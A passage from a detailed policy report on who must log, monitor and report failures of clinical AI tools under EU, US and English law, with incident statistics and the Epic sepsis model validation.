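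Even after that date, many products will be exempt, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. According to the 2026 regulation, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts copies sold later. For example, if a developer first sells an image reader in March 2028, neither the developer nor a hospital that buys the same reader in 2029 will have logging duties under the Act unless the design changes significantly.

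This gives developers a reason to avoid changing old models, even when drift is making them less accurate. It also matters what counts as a significant change. A full retraining might count, but a hospital choosing a new threshold probably would not.

The exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities. Their developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. This deadline may apply to tools sold to public hospitals, depending on whether national law treats those hospitals as public authorities.

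### The device reform that could remove these duties

The rules could change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the EU's two medical device regulations, one for devices in general and one for laboratory tests. As Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, high-risk AI devices would no longer have to comply with the AI Act on top of device law. The Commission would instead add AI requirements to device law through delegated or implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the main law.

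The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Trevino expected the full Parliament to vote around the new year. The Brussels Times reported in *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) that national governments agreed their own negotiating position on 8 December 2026, including plans to streamline the rules for AI devices. Negotiations between the two sides can start once Parliament settles its position.

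The treatment of machinery suggests that hospitals should check whether the final text includes Article 26. The 2026 regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law. The list of provisions the Commission must carry over includes the Act's design requirements, among them Article 12, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, but omits Article 26.

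If lawmakers treated medical devices in the same way, developers would still have to build and keep logs, but hospitals could lose their duties to monitor a system, store its logs and suspend it if it is dangerous. Device law deals mainly with manufacturers, so it has no obvious replacement for those duties. Hospitals' own safety rules would still apply, but these vary by country and few mention AI logs.

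A narrower change is possible without the reform. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 19 but not Articles 26 and 72. Current device law has no clear equivalent to the automatic event log in Article 12, which is a good argument for leaving that article in place.

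The reform has drawn two main complaints about AI. TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the governments' position would lower AI safety requirements and reduce independent checks. Its members earn money from inspections, but its concern about independent checks is fair if only the manufacturer is left to monitor the model. According to Trevino, the industry association MedTech Europe has objected that the drafting leaves manufacturers unsure of their obligations. Nobody can say whether the detailed rules will require an event log until the Commission writes them.

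### Postmarket surveillance under device law

Developers of AI devices have monitoring duties. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires postmarket surveillance, meaning that the manufacturer must actively and systematically gather, record and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life.

The manufacturer needs a written plan with indicators and thresholds for judging whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. For AI that reads brain scans, the indicator might be sensitivity for bleeds, with a threshold of 85%. If sensitivity falls below that, the manufacturer has to reassess the device and may have to change the instructions or the design. The manufacturer must also write a safety report at least once a year for devices in the two highest risk classes and every two years for those in the class below.

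The regulation does not specify where the data must come from, so developers can use complaints, customer surveys and published studies. A developer could therefore run a lawful surveillance system without seeing any logged scores from a hospital. It would then be unlikely to learn of a silent alert that nobody had connected with the model.

Hospitals that build their own devices have a lighter version of this duty. If they meet the conditions of the regulation's in-house exemption, they must review experience from clinical use and correct problems, but no outside body assesses the device. The device therefore seems to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, in which case the hospital would have no duty under that Act to keep an event log.

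### Logs as evidence in court

The new Product Liability Directive gives developers a financial reason to keep logs. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether or not it is a medical device. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

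This is hard to do when the evidence is inside a model. Suppose the woman with pneumonia sues the developer of the deterioration alert. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it may have little evidence to use without a record of the 02:00 score.

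A missing log can also help show that the product itself was defective. Under the directive, courts presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury suffered. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means of logging required by law. Article 12 would be such a requirement, so this argument should become much stronger for medical AI in 2028.

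Logs can also help the developer. If they show a score of 64 and a page sent at 02:00, the claim that the model failed is weaker, and attention shifts to the hospital's pagers.

The retention periods for logs do not match the time limits for legal claims well. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer's liability normally lasts ten years from the sale of the product, or up to 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A log deleted after six months would be gone before most cases reached a court. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Keeping the short entries for years and deleting the bulky artifacts sooner would be a reasonable compromise.

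The directive is aimed at manufacturers, and national law still governs claims that a hospital used a model carelessly. But a party that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. A hospital that retrains a vendor's model without the vendor could become liable in this way. This is less likely if the hospital follows the vendor's procedure for tuning the model.

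### American device rules

No general FDA regulation requires an AI device to keep an event log of its outputs. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends logging security events, such as repeated failed logins, but those entries would not include outputs such as a risk score.

Device makers' main continuing duty comes from the quality-system rules, which since 2 February 2026 have required them to follow ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in the device industry. A maker must gather feedback on its products, investigate complaints, analyse the results and remove the causes of problems. If a radiologist complains that an image reader misses bleeds, the maker should investigate and, if the complaint is right, correct the problem.

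This process depends heavily on complaints, so it is unlikely to detect a silent alert. A maker could also analyse routine logs from its customers. The quality-system rules don't require it to collect those logs, but they would require it to deal with what it found in them.

The FDA can demand more, but only case by case. It can order postmarket surveillance, usually for up to three years, of certain devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can also attach conditions when it authorises a device. It can use these powers to ask for a study of real-world accuracy.

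A maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But under a predetermined change control plan, the agency approves a set of future changes in advance. The plan has three parts: the changes the maker intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of an image reader could get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided sensitivity on a fixed set of scans stayed above 90% and the false alarm rate did not rise. If the retrained version failed the test, the maker could not release it under the plan. The plan can also describe how the maker will monitor the new version and, if necessary, return to the old one.

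These plans are voluntary. A maker that never updates its model doesn't need one, even though that model may be the most exposed to drift. A plan also limits what the maker may change, but it doesn't give the hospital a right to see the monitoring results.

### American rules for record software and discrimination

Federal health-IT rules cover some tools that the FDA does not regulate. The health department certifies electronic record software, and since 1 January 2025 it has required vendors of certified software to provide information about the predictive models they supply. The information must include each model's purpose, its inputs, how the vendor tested it, and how and how often anyone checks its validity and fairness over time. Vendors must also manage these models' risks and publish a summary of how they do so.

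These facts help a hospital plan its monitoring, but they describe the model in general and cannot explain an individual score. The closest the rules come to an error log is a provision requiring certified software to let users comment on certain alerts, and to let the hospital export those comments along with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The provision covers alerts based on written clinical rules but not predictive models, where feedback is needed more.

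In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model-information requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health IT. A hospital that relies on these requirements should check whether they still apply to its vendor, and would be wise to write them into its contract.

Under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding must not discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those that do.

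An event log that records patient groups would be a good way to meet this duty, but the rule does not require one. The rule focuses on inputs, but a model that doesn't use sex as an input can still perform worse for women, and a hospital that only reads the list of inputs won't find out. The rule's explanatory text excludes patient-scheduling tools, so the specific duty would probably not cover the New York model that underestimated missed evening appointments.

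### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains ideas that the agency may later adopt, change or drop. It is not guidance, which would set out the agency's current thinking on how to comply with the law.

The paper discusses options for monitoring these devices after sale and who should do it. The best choice of party may depend on the method. The developer is well placed to run a fixed set of test questions after every update, because it knows when updates happen and can compare versions. Checking whether an answer suited a particular patient requires the patient's record and later diagnosis, which the hospital holds. A company that supplies the underlying language model can detect changes in it, but may not know that anyone is using it for medical advice.

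Because of this third company, the paper also suggests a master file for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build their products. Master files already exist for other parts of devices, such as special plastics. The supplier sends confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker can then refer to the file in its own application, with the supplier's permission, without seeing the contents.

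For a language model, a master file could let the FDA examine how the supplier trained and tested the model while keeping those details from the supplier's customers. The FDA could also avoid reviewing the same model again for each new device. But the file would help with monitoring only if the supplier kept it up to date. If the supplier changed the model in June and updated the file in December, devices would run for six months on a version whose description the FDA had not seen. The hospital could not learn of the change from a confidential file, so it would still need a notice of the change and a version number in its event log.

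### Paired hazard logs in England

Two NHS safety standards in England divide the work more explicitly. DCB0129 applies to the maker of health software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 provides their legal basis. Each party must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use.

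Each also keeps a hazard log. This is a list of ways in which the software could contribute to harm, with their causes, a rating of severity and likelihood, and the measures that reduce the risk. An invented pair of entries for the deterioration alert could look like this:

| | Developer's hazard log | Hospital's hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The score is too low for a patient who is getting worse | The team does not come to a patient who is getting worse |
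| Possible cause | The model relies on day-old blood tests | The page gets lost or the six-hour mute holds it back |
| Control | Show the age of each test, and give no score if the tests are too old | Test the pagers every week, and continue the nurses' usual checks |
| Evidence needed later | Scores and test ages from many hospitals | Times of scores, pages and visits by the team |

The last row shows a gap in the standards. A hazard log is separate from an event log, and neither standard requires an entry for every score or regular measurement of accuracy. Both parties must keep their safety work up to date while the software is in use, but they may lack the data to tell whether a control still works. A hospital can fix this by linking each serious hazard to a figure from its event log, such as the number of low scores based on tests more than 12 hours old.

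An important strength of the standards is that the developer passes its safety case to the hospital, which then adds the risks of its own wards and settings. The hospital would have known what to watch for from the hazard the developer recorded about old blood tests. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so developers and hospitals should confirm which version applies before starting a new safety case.

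UK device law is separate from EU law. Since 16 June 2025, makers of devices sold in Great Britain have had to run postmarket surveillance under a written plan, much as in the EU. Hospitals do not have a matching duty under those regulations.

### Duties, dates and gaps

Some widely used tools are not legally medical devices. A scribe that only drafts a record of a consultation may not be covered by device law, although a product that also suggests a diagnosis is much more likely to be. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The DCB standards cover health software more broadly, so an English hospital may have to keep a hazard log for a scribe that an American hospital could use without any comparable federal duty.

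| Duty | Holder | Start date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Developer | 2 August 2028 for devices | No minimum contents for clinical AI |
| EU: keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Whoever controls them | 2 August 2028 for devices | No duty to share them with the other party |
| EU: monitor use and suspend a dangerous system (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 August 2028 for devices | Depends on the developer's instructions; the reform could remove it |
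| EU: monitoring plan (Article 72) | Developer | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2028 in practice | Hospitals may not supply outcomes |
| EU: postmarket surveillance | Developer | May 2021 | No event log required |
| EU: disclose evidence in product liability cases | Developer, if sued | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Logs may be gone by then |
| US: quality system | Developer | 2 February 2026 for the current rules | Relies heavily on complaints |
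| US: change-control plan | Developer that chooses to have one | Already available | Voluntary |
| US: information about predictive models | Vendor of certified record software | 1 January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 | Describes the model, not its individual outputs |
| US: reduce discrimination by care tools | Organisations with federal health funding | 1 May 2025 | No measurement of accuracy by patient group required |
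| England: hazard log (DCB0129) | Developer | Already in force | Lists possible failures, not actual uses |
| England: hazard log (DCB0160) | Deployer | Already in force | No regular measurement of accuracy required |
| EU: logging by tools that are not devices | Usually nobody | None | Product liability applies, but the high-risk logging rules usually do not |
| US: logging by tools that are not devices | Usually nobody | None | Record-software and discrimination rules cover only some tools |
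| England: hazard logs for health software that is not a device | Developer and deployer | Already in force | No event log required |

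## Do failures get reported outside the hospital?

Incident-reporting laws are older than most medical AI and are separate from the duties to keep logs and monitor a model. These laws usually apply only once somebody connects an injury or a fault with a device, so regulators probably never hear of most of a model's errors.

### From the ward to the regulator

Suppose the alert that missed the woman with pneumonia is a regulated device in the United States, and the hospital's log shows a score of 38 based on day-old blood tests.

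American law puts the duty to report on the hospital, not on individual clinicians. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) treats a hospital as aware of an event once its medical staff have information that reasonably suggests the event occurred. The ward doctor's comment on Thursday, that a page should have come, probably counts as such information. If nobody had connected the patient's collapse with the model, the reporting deadline would not have started to run.

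The hospital's safety team then has to decide whether the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, including through poor design or user error. The team doesn't need proof that it did. Life-threatening illnesses, such as septic shock, count as serious injuries.

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the hospital 10 working days to report the injury to the developer, but that deadline passes before the woman has a final diagnosis. The hospital would also have to tell the FDA if she had died.

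The developer has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA after learning of the injury from any source. It must also investigate the cause and obtain any information missing from the hospital's report, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In this case, the developer could use the hospital's log to rerun the 02:00 score.

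The deadline shortens to five working days if the developer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Under the rule, a company may discover such a risk through "any trend analysis", so a developer that finds the same fault in its own monitoring data could have to meet this deadline.

Near misses are more likely to go unreported. When the insulin assistant answered 20 units, the doctor noticed the mistake and gave 10. Even if the assistant is a regulated device, an American hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The developer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but it may never learn of this one. Physicians' offices are exempt from reporting even deaths.

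### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a developer must report a serious incident to the national authority once the developer finds that the device caused the incident or could reasonably have done so. Serious incidents include events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, so the insulin answer could qualify. National governments must encourage staff and patients to report, but the regulation doesn't itself require hospitals to do so. Some countries, including Germany, have made reporting compulsory for health professionals.

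The EU AI Act's *Article 73* also requires developers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents. These include death, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. To avoid duplicate reports, *Article 73* requires developers of AI medical devices to report only the breaches of fundamental rights. The developer would therefore report the woman's collapse only to the device authority. If the alert missed women so much more often than men that it amounted to unlawful discrimination, the developer would have to report that under the AI Act too.

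The AI Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the developer immediately. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The developer must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities. This should preserve the version that investigators need to rerun. Like the monitoring plan in Article 72, these duties seem not to apply to medical devices until August 2028.

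| Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Death that the device may have contributed to | 10 working days | FDA and developer |
| US hospital | Serious injury that the device may have contributed to | 10 working days | Developer, or the FDA if the developer is unknown |
| US developer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA |
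| EU hospital, device law | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Usually the national device authority |
| EU developer, device law | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
| EU hospital, AI Act | Serious incident | Immediately | Developer first, then the authorities |
| EU developer of a device, AI Act | Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | Authority chosen by the country |

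### What the public record contains

The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The EU restricts access to manufacturers' incident reports, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared*, so most of the public evidence is American.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for consumers accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four most reported product types account for only 82%.

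The two products may have more users, or their makers may report more diligently, so this concentration of reports doesn't show that the products are unusually dangerous. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports.

Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Missing information | AI device reports | All device reports |
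|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 65% comes from the paper's counts (610 of 943 reports), although its text gives 73%. The missing locations matter especially for AI. If ten reports about one locally tuned sepsis model left the location field blank, an analyst couldn't tell from that field whether they came from one hospital or ten. Developers can't always get the missing information. In one report, the maker of the glucose monitor wrote that it had tried several times to contact the user and got no reply.

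### Malfunction, injury or death

MAUDE classified 857 of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but nothing in the reports suggested that it was involved. One widower said that his wife had had many other health problems.

An injury report can be equally misleading. In 2019, a heart analysis from the company HeartFlow gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had severe chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst's mistake, not its software. Investigators have to establish whether the device contributed to the harm, and then whether its AI did, because the injury category doesn't show either.

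A missed diagnosis is hard to classify because an AI device can miss a patient while performing as advertised. The rule defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or perform as intended, and the specifications include claims on the label. If the label gives a sensitivity of 60%, the developer can argue that the woman with pneumonia was among the 40% of cases the alert was expected to miss. The hospital would still have to report her injury, because that duty doesn't depend on a malfunction. But if a missed patient recovers without serious injury, the miss may not be reportable.

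Babic and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the prediction may still have been reasonable. A report about a single patient can't show whether the model is badly calibrated.

The same difficulty applies to drift, which analysts can usually detect only across many patients. Babic and colleagues conclude that the American system has no way to report it. That may be too strong, because a device whose sensitivity had fallen from a labelled 90% to 75% would arguably no longer meet its specifications. But someone would have to measure the fall first, and it would be filed on the form alongside broken hardware. EU law fits drift better because it counts deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. It also requires developers to report a significant rise in individually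 non-serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefits and risks.

Babic and colleagues propose that developers report every quarter on major changes to training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. Developers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests new reporting fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between its training data and the patients it serves. Both ideas would help, but a nurse reporting a collapse can't fill in such fields, and the developer would need the hospital's data to do so.

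The number of reports is also a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. A remote heart-monitoring platform in the study had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions. Nobody was badly hurt in either case, but the platform had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, a failure that could kill a patient.

### Injuries linked to AI devices

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reproduces a February 2026 Reuters investigation based on FDA reports, court records and interviews. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

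The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. After the company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports included an allegation that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged, and both are suing.

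Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the injuries happened. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits.

The rise in reports justifies an investigation but doesn't settle the dispute. Surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, and the lawsuits may have prompted more reports. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points. An error about an instrument's position could instead come from the tracking system, which is older than the AI. A record of what the screen showed and which functions were running would help investigators tell these explanations apart.

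Two other cases involve no reported injuries. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound scans, had mislabelled body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed, but declined to explain each incident fully. Outsiders can't check that conclusion without the heart recordings and the algorithm's outputs.

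### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report is, because someone has decided that the product needs correcting. A recall doesn't always mean removing the product, and for software it may just be an update.

TechTarget describes a study that matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays in functioning for another 44. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for comparable devices.

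*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports recalls for 5.8% of the AI devices it reviewed and adverse-event reports for 5.2%, and describes both rates as lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices might have fewer faults, or their faults might be harder to notice. Many are also too new to have been recalled yet.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the 950 devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports the study's suggestion that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers to notice faults. The study left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so it would miss a dangerous model that a developer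 quietly fixed.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) examined 903 authorised AI devices and found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly had about three times the recall risk of others, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71 times, so this estimate is very uncertain.

### Attempts to fill the gap

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, is working on both performance data and incident reports. In November 2026, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

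In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) describes the project as having an advisory group of hospitals, over 12 months of data and public dashboards. Recruitment will run until March 2027, so full results may not come before 2028. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system, but Schabacker described a more modest framework that hospitals would help to build.

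ECRI has also opened its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service dating from 1972, to reports of errors and near misses involving AI. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they warn developers, hospitals and regulators. The network accepts reports about AI tools in general, so a hospital can report a faulty AI scribe even if it isn't legally a medical device.

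A reporting network still depends on people recognising errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of responses, an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and may have attracted people already worried about AI, so these are not national rates. But if about a third of these respondents can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, a reporting network will miss many.

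Specialty registries collect routine results instead of waiting for complaints. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which compares imaging tools' outputs with radiologists' reports and lets a hospital compare its results with those of other sites. If a tool begins to miss bleeds at one hospital but not at others, the local scanner or settings are a likely cause. If it gets worse everywhere after an update, it makes sense to check with the developer first. Because the registry relies on radiologists' reports, it can miss errors that the radiologist and the tool both make.

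### Human reports and automatic logs

Human reports and automatic logs catch different failures.

| Failure | Report by a person | Automatic log |
|---|---|---|
| A low score that nobody connects with a patient's collapse | Usually misses it | Catches it once someone links the score to the outcome |
| A page that never arrives | Catches it if staff expected a page | Catches it if the log covers delivery |
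| A wrong insulin dose that the doctor corrects | Catches it if the doctor takes the time to report it | Records the answer, but someone or something must check it |
| A screen that misleads a surgeon about an instrument's position | Catches it if the surgeon notices | Misses it unless the log also contains the true position |
| A gradual fall in sensitivity | Usually misses it | Catches it if there is enough ground truth |
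| Bad advice from a chatbot on a private phone | Catches it if the user admits to it | Misses it |

In Fang and colleagues' experiment on stored scans, a single product missed 532 bleeds, which is more than half the total number of reports that Babic and colleagues found for AI devices over 14 years. The comparison is rough, since the researchers had chosen scans with an unusually high share of bleeds, and radiologists would catch many of the misses in practice. Still, a log can produce a reliable count of errors this common, while voluntary reporting can't. Because a log also records the uses that went well, it can be used to calculate an error rate.

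People are better than the log at describing failures it wasn't designed to record. A surgeon can report that the picture on the screen didn't match what she saw, or a nurse can report that two alarms sounded alike. The hospital can use such reports to decide what to add to the log.

A hospital could have its software attach the patient's recent model records to every incident report. When the nurse reported that a patient had deteriorated unnoticed, she wouldn't need to suspect the model or even know it existed. The safety team would receive her account and the night's 23 scores, including the 38 at 02:00, along with the age of the blood tests used to calculate that score.

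## Who should keep the log and watch it?

Somebody has to store those 23 scores, pay for the storage, and check the scores after the many nights when no nurse files a report. American law leaves most of these duties unassigned, and the FDA has asked for advice twice. Its 2025 request, about measuring AI devices in real use, drew more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Its August discussion paper on generative AI (FDA, 2026) drew more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Hospitals mostly answered that developers should do the monitoring, while developers mostly answered that existing rules already require them to do enough.

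### What hospitals, developers and patients want

In December 2025, the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care providers, accepted that AI devices need checking after sale but argued that developers "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". One reason is that many AI systems are a "black box" to the hospital, which makes it harder to find the flaw behind a bad score. The other is that rural hospitals and those serving poor areas may have nobody to run the checks, and the association says many of them have not deployed AI tools for that reason.

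The association wants standards for developers that specify what to measure, which results call for a closer look, and what to tell users about performance. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do the monitoring. In October 2026, provider groups made the same case about generative AI, arguing that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

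The hospital association's proposal has a large gap because it would exempt clinical decision support, meaning software whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently. The association asked the FDA for this exemption because some of these tools are in use for only a few months. Epic sold the first version of its sepsis model without FDA clearance. If regulators treated such a score as decision support, its developer would not have to meet the standards that the hospitals want.

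Device makers point to the quality-system rules, which already cover every device they sell. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) notes that these rules already require manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, adds that manufacturers already collect device logs along with complaints. AdvaMed, another trade group, fears that new rules would duplicate this work, and says there is "no one-size-fits all approach to performance monitoring". An image reader and a chatbot need different checks, so a single test for every AI device would work poorly.

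MDMA also argues that locked models, which don't change by themselves after sale, may carry lower risk and need no postmarket monitoring. Locking removes one cause of error, but a locked model can still make errors when a laboratory changes its test kits or a ward fills with sicker patients. Epic's sepsis model was locked when it had problems in 2020.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and health systems, says it wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. It warns that if duties jumped at a category boundary, manufacturers would design their products to stay just below that boundary.

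Patient advocates want open monitoring that also counts harm too small for an incident report. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as "extra visits, extra tests, confusion about why their care plan changed", or distress. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked that developers disclose when they update a model and that patients learn how AI affects their care.

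A hospital could follow up every false alarm for a month or so and use its appointment system to count the extra visits and tests. That system doesn't record confusion and distress, so somebody has to ask patients about them. At an FDA meeting in November 2024, the patient advocate Cordovano proposed letting patients give structured feedback on generative AI, but pointed to an obstacle: "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care". She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know, MedTech Dive reported.

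Others favour sharing the work. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) says there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI in healthcare, and suggests that the FDA, developers and hospitals design the oversight together. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, also supports a public-private system, but warns that developers and hospitals won't contribute data voluntarily unless they have a reason to and the costs stay low. The FDA's advisers have disagreed about whether developers or health systems are accountable. One of them, Peter Elkin, put local governance first because "value sets are often local", according to RAPS.

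### Who has the evidence, and who wants it?

| | Developer | Deployer | Third party, such as a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the outcomes? | Only those that hospitals send | Yes, except for patients who go elsewhere | Only those that members send |
| Holds the model's internals? | Yes, unless it rents the model | Only if it runs the model itself | Rarely |
| Can compare hospitals? | Yes, if they share data | Only its own sites | Yes |
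| Gains from finding errors? | Partly | Partly | Depends on who pays |

The hospitals are right that developers know more about the model. But if regulators gave developers the whole job, hospitals would still have to supply the later diagnoses and have someone on staff check that they were correct.

Developers do have the advantage in comparing sites, since a single hospital has no way to know that its results are unusual.

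Developers and hospitals both have mixed motives for looking for faults. A developer that finds one can fix it before more patients get hurt, but may also have to report it, pay for the correction and explain it to customers considering renewal. A hospital that finds a fault creates a record that it knew about it. If its monitoring chart shows more missed patients in March and nobody acts until July, a patient injured in May could use the chart in court. Both may therefore search less thoroughly than patients would want, and patients, who gain most from the search, hold almost none of the data.

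A third party avoids some of this, depending on who funds it. If developers pay for the tests and choose the tester, lenient testers will get more business. If hospitals pay, small hospitals may not join.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that vendors should supply products that keep working, though in her experience "that's not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. The same article reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale, in return for more monitoring afterwards. This arrangement would protect patients only if someone did the monitoring.

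### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It told customers that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model by the time a large independent test appeared in 2021.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan reported that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63.

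| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model flagged a patient with sepsis | 843 |
| Model flagged a patient without sepsis | 6,128 |
| Model missed a patient with sepsis | 1,709 |
| Model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics | 183 |

The last row matters most to a hospital because it covers the patients an alert could have helped. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

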